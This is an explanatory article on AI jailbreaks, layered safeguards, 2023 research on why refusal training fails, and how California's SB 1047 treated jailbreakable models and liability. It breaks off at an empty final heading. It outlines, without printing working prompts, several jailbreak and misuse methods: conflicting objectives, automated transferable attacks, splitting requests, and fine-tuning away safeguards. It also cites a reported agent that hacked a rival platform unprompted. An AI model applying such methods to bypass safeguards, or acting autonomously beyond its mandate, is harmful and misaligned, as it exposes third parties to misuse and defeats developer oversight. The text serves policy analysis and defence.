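# Jailbreaks, AI safety regulation and responsibility for misuse

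## What a jailbreak is and who might answer for the harm

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it does what its safeguards exist to prevent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. The companies that build these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a computer break-in, and put further checks around them. Attackers keep getting past these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a cycle in which developers patch one weakness and attackers look for the next.

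This has led to two disputes. The first is over whether the ease of jailbreaking counts against safety regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful models, thought it did, arguing that no model could satisfy such a law. Others answered that a developer who knows jailbreaks are coming must plan for them. The second dispute is over who is responsible when someone uses a jailbroken model to do harm. That person has plainly done wrong, but the business that offered the model to the public and the company that trained it both had some power to prevent the harm, and people disagree about whether either should be liable.

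### What counts as a jailbreak

A developer might train a model to help pupils with homework by giving hints but never the finished answer. If a pupil asks for the answer outright, the model gives a hint. But the pupil may find an odd way of wording the request that gets the full solution. This is a jailbreak, and the pupil has done it only by typing, without changing the software.

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model had been refusing to do. Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), notes that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data. The immediate result is forbidden text if the model is a plain chatbot, but it may be an action if the model is an agent, which can run software and open a firm's files. Some jailbreaks release nothing dangerous, because developers often deliberately block harmless requests as a precaution. A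 user who gets one of those requests through has bypassed a safeguard without gaining much.

People confuse jailbreaks with three other problems, and the confusion matters for the question of blame because the culprit differs.

Prompt injection is the attack most often confused with jailbreaking. As iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes it, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email that an assistant reads for its owner. The owner has asked for nothing improper and may be the victim. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, complained in a March 2024 post that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's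 trusted instructions with untrusted text from elsewhere, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters.

The line between jailbreaks and prompt injection is less clear in practice. Users can also type the injected instruction themselves. In an example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a person gets a translation program to print a silly phrase instead of a translation, which overrides the program's instructions but breaks no safety rule. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to mean giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, which includes jailbreaks. Its finding that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time is therefore a poor guide to jailbreaks alone.

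Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a person who wants forbidden output can remove the safeguards by retraining the model instead of persuading it with prompts. This can take little data. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers suppressed dangerous knowledge and tried to make it hard to restore, researchers reversed the protections with fewer than 100 training examples. The developer doesn't see this happening and cannot recall the copies. But someone who jailbreaks a model on the developer's own servers leaves a record of prompts there, and the developer can block the technique for everyone at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

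Finally, a model can do harm that nobody asked for. It may malfunction, or it may be misaligned, meaning inclined to act in ways that conflict with what people intend. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent hacked a rival platform by itself. Such a case has no malicious user, so nobody can argue, as they can in every jailbreak case, that the user is the real wrongdoer.

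### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are all the measures meant to prevent a model's misuse. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. To strengthen it, developers collect attacks that worked and train the model to resist them. This method needs examples of each failure, so defenses tend to lag behind attacks. There are also a great many attacks to collect. One project that Bengio and colleagues cite gathered over 60,000 successful ones from the public.

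Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that screen the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives, and block those that look dangerous. Many requests look the same whoever sends them. A company's security engineer and a thief, for example, may both want a list of the flaws in a piece of software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company dealt with this in Claude Fable 5, a model it had withdrawn for over two weeks that June after the US government acted on a report of one jailbreak. Anthropic set the classifiers to block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with a band of requests that were probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attackers but also frustrates more honest customers. The margin also means that an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifiers may obtain only something harmless.

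Monitoring works more slowly. The developer searches usage records for patterns of abuse, and can then close accounts or repair the safeguard that failed. This requires keeping records, and for Fable 5 Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days. That change had real drawbacks with customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Developers can also restrict who can use a model. Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

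None of these layers is reliable alone, so developers stack them to make an attacker get past all of them. This is called defense in depth. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that an attack gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But an attacker who can try a thousand times has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of getting through at least once. It therefore matters a good deal whether anyone notices and shuts the account after the first fifty failures. The misses may well be related, because wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the classifier. In that case, each attack has a better than one in a thousand chance of getting through.

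### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one specific forbidden thing and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a whole class of forbidden requests.

What counts as a universal jailbreak is a matter of convention. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or computer security. Anthropic uses no such cut-off and refers to a wide range of harmful behaviors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rates breadth on a scale from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, zero means that a technique works for only one action or target, and three means that it works, without redesign, for at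 least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Two organizations can therefore agree on what a model did but disagree about whether the jailbreak was universal.

The breadth of a jailbreak matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. Someone attacking a company's network needs to find a way in, write a program that exploits it, and avoid detection. If a jailbreak helps with only one of these steps, the attacker has to do the others some other way. In a July 2026 post on its safeguards, Anthropic reasons that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step. But a narrow jailbreak can also be serious if what it unlocks is dangerous enough. Under Anthropic's proposed severity scale, a single output, such as an unknown and critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher rating even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

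A developer can accept that narrow jailbreaks will turn up and still aim to make universal ones hard to find. That was Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5. In its June statement, the company said that every safeguard used in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find universal ones eventually.

### The people in the chain

Suppose a company trains a model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the model into a coding assistant. A customer finds a jailbreak on social media, uses it to write a program that locks up other people's files, and attacks a hospital. Five parties are connected to the harm: the developer, the deployer, the user, whoever posted the jailbreak, and the hospital.

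According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows the model's limitations and the ways it is known to fail, but not how people will use it. In a jailbreak case, the developer also has most of the technical power, at least while the model runs on its own servers, because it can retrain the model, add a classifier or cut off an account.

The deployer, the firm that builds the model into a product, is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Yet it adapts the model for the setting in which the harm happens. It decides which files and tools an agent can reach, it can filter what goes in and out, and it can require a person to approve risky actions. It also picks the model, and that choice counts for a lot: FAR.AI tested four leading models and found that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between them. (Readers of European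 law need some care with the word. In the EU's AI Act, as Reed and colleagues warn, "deployer" means the party that this account calls the user, and the developer is the "provider".)

The user knows best what the output is for. Reed and colleagues are mostly concerned with honest users, such as a bank whose AI system behaves unexpectedly because someone further up the supply chain introduced a defect and didn't disclose it. They conclude that holding one party wholly responsible would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. In a jailbreak, however, the user knows what is happening, while the developer and deployer do not. That is a strong reason to hold the user responsible first, but it doesn't fully settle who should answer for the harm. The user may be impossible to identify or have no money, and the developer and deployer can be unaware of a particular attack while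 knowing that attacks of its kind occur.

The person who finds a jailbreak often knows about it before the developer does and controls who hears of it next. Many finders are researchers who want the jailbreak fixed, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the industry makes this needlessly hard. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Probing a model for harmful output breaks its terms of use, so even looking for a jailbreak may carry legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic run paid programs for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and many finders prefer to publish on X. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical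 weapon, and received an automated reply. Both writers work in this field and are advocating for change, though the exclusions they describe are in the companies' published terms. Any rule about responsibility would have to distinguish finders who publish a working technique from those who report it privately.

The hospital had no part in this. It could have kept better backups, but it had no control over the model and may never learn that the attacker used one.

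### Regulation and liability

The law can act on such a chain in two main ways. Regulation sets duties before any harm occurs. A statute might require developers to test their models, keep certain safeguards running or report serious incidents, and an official can penalize a company that neglects a duty even if nobody has yet been harmed. Liability applies after harm has happened, when a court orders someone to pay for it.

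Liability comes in two basic forms. Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person or firm would take in the same position. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

If the hospital sued the developer for negligence, the case would depend largely on the model's safeguards. A jailbreak alone would prove little if every comparable model can also be jailbroken, so the hospital would do better to show that the developer had left out a precaution its competitors take. Such evidence is becoming easier to get. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defenses that at least one developer already uses in its products. A model that falls below it is open to attacks that other companies have learned to stop. Under strict liability, the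 quality of the safeguards would not matter. The hospital would still have to link its loss to the model, and the developer would still argue that the criminal's actions came between the model and the loss. Tort law, which governs such claims, has long-standing rules on that defense.

Jailbreaks are predictable, which affects each of these tools differently. Predictability is a good objection to a regulation that demands a model nobody can jailbreak, since no developer could comply. It has little force against a regulation that demands testing, layered safeguards and quick repairs, because a developer can comply even if its model is still jailbroken. In negligence, predictability tends to help the victim. Reed and colleagues observe that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and on what the defendant did to prevent it. A developer that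 has publicly said that jailbreaks will happen can hardly call one unforeseeable, so it has to argue that it did enough to prevent it.

If a developer's knowledge counts against it in a negligence claim, the developer has a reason to know less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help a plaintiff. They suspect that this explains some unanswered jailbreak reports, but they offer no direct evidence of the motive, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. The incentive is real whether or not it explains those cases, and regulation can counter it by requiring developers to accept reports and fix the problems they reveal within a set time.

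## Early evidence that safeguards could always be bypassed (2023 to early 2024)

Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022. OpenAI and its rivals updated their models in response, and people could still think of each jailbreak as a bug that the next update would fix. Three research papers from 2023 gave reasons to doubt this, and an essay in March 2024 argued that even a model nobody could jailbreak would still be open to misuse. Opponents of SB 1047 drew on these ideas a few months later. The experiments used models that are now long out of date, so their success rates don't apply to current models.

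### Two explanations for why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. One is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or writing something implausible, and the model may then answer.

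The other explanation was mismatched generalization. A model learns language from a very wide range of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. The model may therefore process a request in an unusual form that the safety training never covered, and answer it like any other.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new attacks, which they tested alongside popular ones on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none. The best single attack on each model got answers to 94 percent of the requests from GPT-4 and 84 percent from Claude, and for every request, at least one attack worked on each of these models. The researchers then tested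 317 new requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of three attacks worked for 96 percent of these requests on GPT-4 and 99 percent on Claude.

An attack counted as successful if it produced an on-topic answer. The researchers didn't score whether the answers were correct, though they thought many looked informative and accurate. Some requests were mild, such as one about which tools would cut down a stop sign. The figures therefore measure how often refusal training failed, and are weak evidence of how much harm an attacker could have done.

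To test whether the attacks worked for the reasons proposed, Wei and colleagues took two of them and replaced the part meant to make the model's objectives conflict with a substitute that should have created no conflict. Success on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 percent for one attack and from 25 percent to zero for the other. This is fairly good evidence for competing objectives, but it is indirect because the researchers could not examine the companies' models or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combined several techniques.

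The paper also gave reasons to expect that neither patches nor bigger models would end the problem. Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude specifically against role-play attacks, and all of them failed, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75 percent of the requests. But the fix was crude, because Claude also refused a harmless question framed as role-play, and other kinds of attack still worked. Some attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo only because it couldn't understand them, while the more capable GPT-4 understood them and complied.

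Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks might be inherent to the safety training methods used in 2023, which leaves open the possibility that better methods could prevent them. They thought safety mechanisms would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter may miss a disguised request that the model can read.

### Attacks that carried over between models

The jailbreaks people shared online took some ingenuity to write. Later that July, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could find jailbreaks automatically. The team searched for attacks on small open-weight models that they could run themselves, then tried those attacks on commercial models, using only the access that any customer has.

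| Model | Answered when asked plainly | Answered under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |

The percentages are shares of 388 harmful requests. The right-hand column counts a request as answered if any of several attacks worked on it. With GPT-3.5, one of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, which raised the total to nearly 100 percent.

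These results meant that developers could no longer count on failed attempts to warn them of an attack. An attacker can fail thousands of times on a private copy of an open-weight model without anyone noticing, and the company whose product is the real target sees only the finished attack.

The same attacks worked about 40 times as often on GPT-3.5 as on Claude 2, so the models were not equally vulnerable. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that newer models seemed to resist better, and that this counted somewhat against the prediction that attackers would always succeed. But they suspected that the comparison was misleading. Vicuna, one of the open-weight models they used to build the attacks, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so those attacks may have suited OpenAI's models unusually well. Claude 2's chat interface also seemed to screen requests with a separate filter, which the team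 got past in at least one case with some extra manual work.

Zou and colleagues were pessimistic largely because of the history of image recognition. Researchers in that field had known for about a decade that tiny changes to a picture can make a model misread it, but no defense was widely used in practice. The best ones were slow, made the model less accurate and stopped only narrow kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues asked whether the same would happen with language models. They left open whether training against automated attacks would help, and expected their own examples to stop working soon because they had warned the companies before publishing.

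### What the impossibility proof covers

Experiments like these can show that particular models failed, but not that every future model will. In April 2023, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues had tried to prove a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*.

Their proof treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. This is less strange than it sounds, because a model learns from the writing of both polite and abusive people and can imitate either. Safety training makes the bad source rare. Call its share of the mixture α. The proof also assumes that the bad source stays bad on average whatever the prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from the good source's text by at least a fixed amount, β, with each sentence. If all this holds and α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost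 as badly as the bad source. The number of sentences needed is at most about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

where ε is how far short of the bad source's behavior the model may fall.

The prompt changes which source the model is likely to be imitating. Each sentence typical of the bad source raises the odds that the next one will come from it too. Suppose the bad source starts with a share of one in a million and each sentence multiplies its odds by ten. After six sentences the two sources are level, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives a prompt length of eight sentences. If better safety training makes the bad source's share a million times smaller, or one in a trillion, the prompt needs only six more sentences, for a total of fourteen.

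Wolf and colleagues proved similar results for two common precautions. A developer can begin every conversation with instructions to behave well, or have the model write several answers and show only the best-behaved one. Either precaution lengthens the prompt an attacker needs but does not make an attack impossible.

These results don't show that every jailbreak is easy to find. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but the proof constructs it by sampling text from the bad source, which nobody can extract from a real model. In their experiments, the researchers instead used a copy of the model that they had retrained to misbehave. The prompts it produced were only a few sentences long and worked on the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, so the search can be easy. But the behaviors they tested were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to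 immigration. Getting a long and correct set of technical instructions is harder, and the proof doesn't establish how much harder because it scores only the model's next sentence.

The theorem also doesn't apply to behavior that a developer has removed altogether, since α is then zero. A developer might try this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by making the model unlearn it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists both as common measures, but warns that people can get around them by supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training.

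Finally, the theorem applies only to a model on its own. A company that sells access to a model can also put a classifier in front of it, limit the length of prompts or close suspicious accounts. The proof doesn't cover these measures, though Wolf and colleagues noted that a length limit might serve as a guardrail in theory. Their result is a good reason to expect that refusal training alone will keep failing, but it can't establish how much effort a given attack on a given service will take.

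### Misuse without a jailbreak

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that jailbreaks might be fixable, but argued that fixing them would not prevent misuse because attackers often don't need a jailbreak.

A model usually lacks the context that makes a request harmful. Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the criminal never shows to the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would block a lot of legitimate work.

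An attacker can also divide a harmful project into innocent parts. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They also argued that a propagandist could have a model summarize true news stories accurately and then add the misleading context separately.

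Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defenses belong downstream, where attackers put a model's output to use. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. These defenses also work whichever model the attacker chose, which matters because some developers will release models without safeguards, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) pointed out two months later. Narayanan and Kapoor still saw a role for the company hosting a model, because it can review hundreds of requests from one account and so has far more information than a model judging a single request.

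They granted some exceptions. Developers should train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Memorized copyrighted text was another exception. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader objected, since a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. Even so, they thought refusing to make any nude images was a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, while refusing to write any emails was hard to justify.

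The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with a number of their points but objected to the blanket conclusion. Some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, he wrote, and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it. He argued that choosing between them takes care, and that a general statement excluding either doesn't help.

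The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that training models to refuse was not useless, and O'Keefe accepted that many safety measures belong outside the model. They still disagreed about how many important cases resemble phishing.

### Phishing emails and help with a pathogen

Narayanan and Kapoor have a much stronger argument on phishing. A forbidden phishing email looks the same as a permitted email, so no amount of training will let a model reliably tell them apart. Good defenses exist at the receiving end, where scanners check incoming messages. When a scanner misses a phishing email, the damage can be serious for the victim, but it is usually limited, and the scanner's operator can learn from the mistake.

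Help with a pathogen is different, even though they used it as an example of the same pattern. Many of the relevant questions are ordinary biology, but few honest people need instructions for making a dangerous virus spread more easily. A developer can have the model refuse to give those instructions without refusing to discuss cell cultures. An attacker could try to break the forbidden question into harmless ones, but would have to know which questions to ask and how to put the answers together, and a person who knows that much needs the model less. Refusals are therefore more of an obstacle to a novice than to a trained biologist.

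Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. If so, a refusal would prevent little. This was a claim about what models could add in early 2024, and it gets weaker as models become better at guiding people through practical difficulties. Later defenses, such as controls on materials and preparation for epidemics, would still be needed. But they are a poor substitute for stopping an attack early, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

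The two cases differ in how much harm each kind of mistake does. Refusing to write any emails would block a great many legitimate uses to prevent a harm that other defenses already reduce. Refusing a narrow band of biology questions inconveniences some researchers but may prevent a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned this way about nude images, and the same reasoning supports O'Keefe's position on pathogens. Refusals that can be jailbroken are still worth the inconvenience if they stop enough attackers.

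Developers have since relied more heavily on such measures. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) described companies planning to use refusal training and monitoring to keep dangerous abilities from bad actors, and noted that Anthropic had already activated stricter safeguards for its latest model. But few people now propose relying on the model alone. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends defense in depth, with control of the training data as the first layer. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute found many of the criticisms of model-level regulation compelling. It also reported supporters' main argument, that acting when a company trains or releases a model can reduce many later misuses at once.

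Narayanan and Kapoor also considered who should be responsible for misuse. If safety were a property of the model, a company could be held liable only when its safety guarantees failed. They thought the simplicity of this rule was one reason people wanted the idea to be true. Without it, they called the question of responsibility "extremely messy." As a first step, they proposed that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also believed that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of the bad ones, but they saw no legal way to make developers do this.

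## What California's SB 1047 asked of a model that could be jailbroken (February to August 2024)

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. The California Legislature amended it ten times and passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so no court ever interpreted it.

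The amendments changed what the bill required of a developer whose model could be jailbroken. The April version required a developer to judge a model by what it could do with its safeguards removed, and then to keep checking that users could not bypass those safeguards. The final version required reasonable care, which a developer could take even if people sometimes jailbroke its model.

### Which models, and who enforced the rules

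The bill applied only to very large "covered models", which early drafts defined as models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and any model likely to perform as well on standard tests. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, includes Wiener's estimate that the largest existing models had taken only about 10²⁵ operations. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models and would not have covered those that researchers jailbroke in 2023.

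In June, legislators dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. Supporters of regulation complained that this would weaken the law over time, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. A cheaper model might be just as dangerous and easy to jailbreak, but its developer would have no duties under the bill. The final text let a state agency change the threshold for the number of operations starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum would rise only with inflation.

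The early drafts created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. It would issue guidance and receive developers' certifications, and the attorney general would take violators to court. The final text dropped the division. Developers would report directly to the attorney general, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations and guidance. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it left their claims under other laws untouched.

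### Judging a model without its safeguards

The California Legislature's April 8 draft required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

The bill defined a hazardous capability as a model's ability to enable certain severe harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. These harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes committed by a model acting on its own; and other threats of comparable severity.

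Developers also had to account for how people might modify the model after training. The draft defined post-training modifications to include giving the model new tools, training it further and removing its safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had altered the model to demonstrate it.

Refusal training therefore could not qualify a model for a positive safety determination. Suppose a model could plan a devastating attack on the power grid but refused every request to do so. Its developer had to treat the model as having that capability, because somebody might remove the refusals. An ordinary jailbreak changes only the prompt, so it is debatable whether it would have counted as a modification. The answer would have made little difference, since the developer already had to assume that the safeguards could be removed.

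Industry groups objected that nobody can test a model before training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that, before training, developers only had to decide whether they could make the determination, and that most developers probably could not yet. A developer could still make the determination in advance if the new model would be no more capable than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had a determination.

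Developers without a determination could still train and release a model, but they had to protect it from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and put reasonable safeguards in place. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that somebody would use it to cause one of the listed disasters, which the bill called critical harms.

Another duty came close to requiring a model that nobody could jailbreak. Developers had to reevaluate their safeguards periodically, as "reasonably necessary to ensure" that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. The 2023 research had given developers good reason to doubt they could ever ensure this. A court might have read "reasonably necessary" as requiring no more than regular checks, but a cautious company lawyer would have worried about "cannot". The bill still included "cannot remove or bypass" in early June,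 but the final text requires an annual reevaluation and doesn't mention bypassing.

### How the standard loosened

In the April 16 draft, legislators renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and let developers choose whether to seek one. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces that draft.

The California Legislature's June 5 draft lowered the standard for the exemption. A developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than exclude the possibility. The draft specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators made a similar change for developers without the exemption. In April, such a developer's protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would prevent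 critical harms. In June, the safeguards only had to prevent an unreasonable risk of those harms, which left room for an occasional jailbreak.

Two weeks later, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, proposed removing the exemption. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee wrote that having developers assess a model that did not yet exist was confusing. It also saw little sense in treating all models above a certain size as risky and then fully exempting some of them. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript.

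From then on, every developer of a covered model had the same duties, and the bill referred to the risk of critical harm instead of hazardous capabilities. This gave safeguards a larger role, because a classifier that screens a model's answers can reduce the risk to the public without changing the model's capabilities. Under the final text, developers had to take safeguards into account in their testing "as appropriate" and still assess what might happen if somebody modified the model.

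### Reasonable care

The July 3 draft still required a protocol that provided reasonable assurance, according to a summary by the law firm Foley. In August, legislators replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care, which shifted the focus from how safe the model would turn out to be to what the developer did to make it safe. Courts also had long experience of judging this kind of duty, because California's Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

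Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. From 2026, an outside auditor would check its compliance every year.

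The bill also required developers to send the attorney general an annual statement that covered the risk of their protocol being inadequate. This suggests legislators expected some safeguards to fail and did not regard every failure as a violation.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The court would also compare the protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these considerations was conclusive, so a developer could not have defended poor safeguards just by showing that other developers' safeguards were equally poor.

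The final text also banned a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. As worded, the ban applied no matter how careful the developer had been. But the word "unreasonable" would presumably have let a court weigh the danger against the precautions, so a model that people could jailbreak only with great effort might well have been allowed.

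The bill would have required developers to report some jailbreaks. They would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident, which included a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak that got a model to help with biological weapons could easily have qualified, while a narrow one that produced rude jokes would not have.

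### When the attorney general could act

The August amendments also changed when the attorney general could win a penalty. Under the April 8 draft, a court could fine a developer for a violation that had hurt nobody, but could order preventive measures, such as deleting the model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

The final text reversed this. A court could impose a fine only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, without meeting that condition. The attorney general could therefore have sued over a model with reckless safeguards before anyone misused it, but would normally have obtained only an injunction.

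### What counted as the model's contribution

A harm counted as critical only if a covered model, or a copy derived from it, had "caused or materially enabled" it. The bill didn't define "materially enabled". The phrase plainly covered some harm done by human criminals, so a developer could not escape responsibility just because a user had made the final decision. It excluded trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's notes. Courts would have had to decide the cases in between.

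The final text was more specific about cyberattacks. It covered them only if the model carried out the attack itself or provided "precise instructions" for it, so a general lesson in network security would not have been enough.

Another clause excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Earlier drafts had counted harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that test excused too much. Under it, the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree could argue that anyone can pick up a knife. The committee's replacement excluded only harm from publicly accessible information.

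The committee admitted that its replacement was imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced model. The final text addressed this by requiring a source "other than a covered model", so a developer could not excuse its own model's answer by showing that a competitor's covered model would give the same one. It remained unclear whether a jailbroken covered model's answer would still count as coming from a covered model after somebody published it on a website, where others could find it with a search engine.

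### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) can remove safeguards, so the bill had to settle who was responsible for the result.

The June 5 draft treated a fine-tuned copy as a separate model if the extra training used more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. The committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer remained responsible unless the fine-tuning exceeded that threshold, in which case responsibility passed to whoever had done it.

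The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as much text. Somebody could clearly change a model a great deal without coming near the threshold, though the comparison doesn't show that so little training would make a safe model dangerous.

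By late August, legislators had added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, so the computing threshold was the harder one to reach.

The final text seems to contain a drafting error in its definition of a derived copy, for which the original developer stayed responsible. The definition included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning both used less than the threshold amount of computing and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap fine-tuning most likely to strip a model's safeguards. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, and a separate section required courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

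Under SB 1047, a user who only typed prompts did not become responsible for the model as a developer, however much the jailbreak changed its behavior. The same was true of a deployer that combined the model with its own software without retraining it. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted the original developer's liability to customers in exchange for access to the model.

### The water plant

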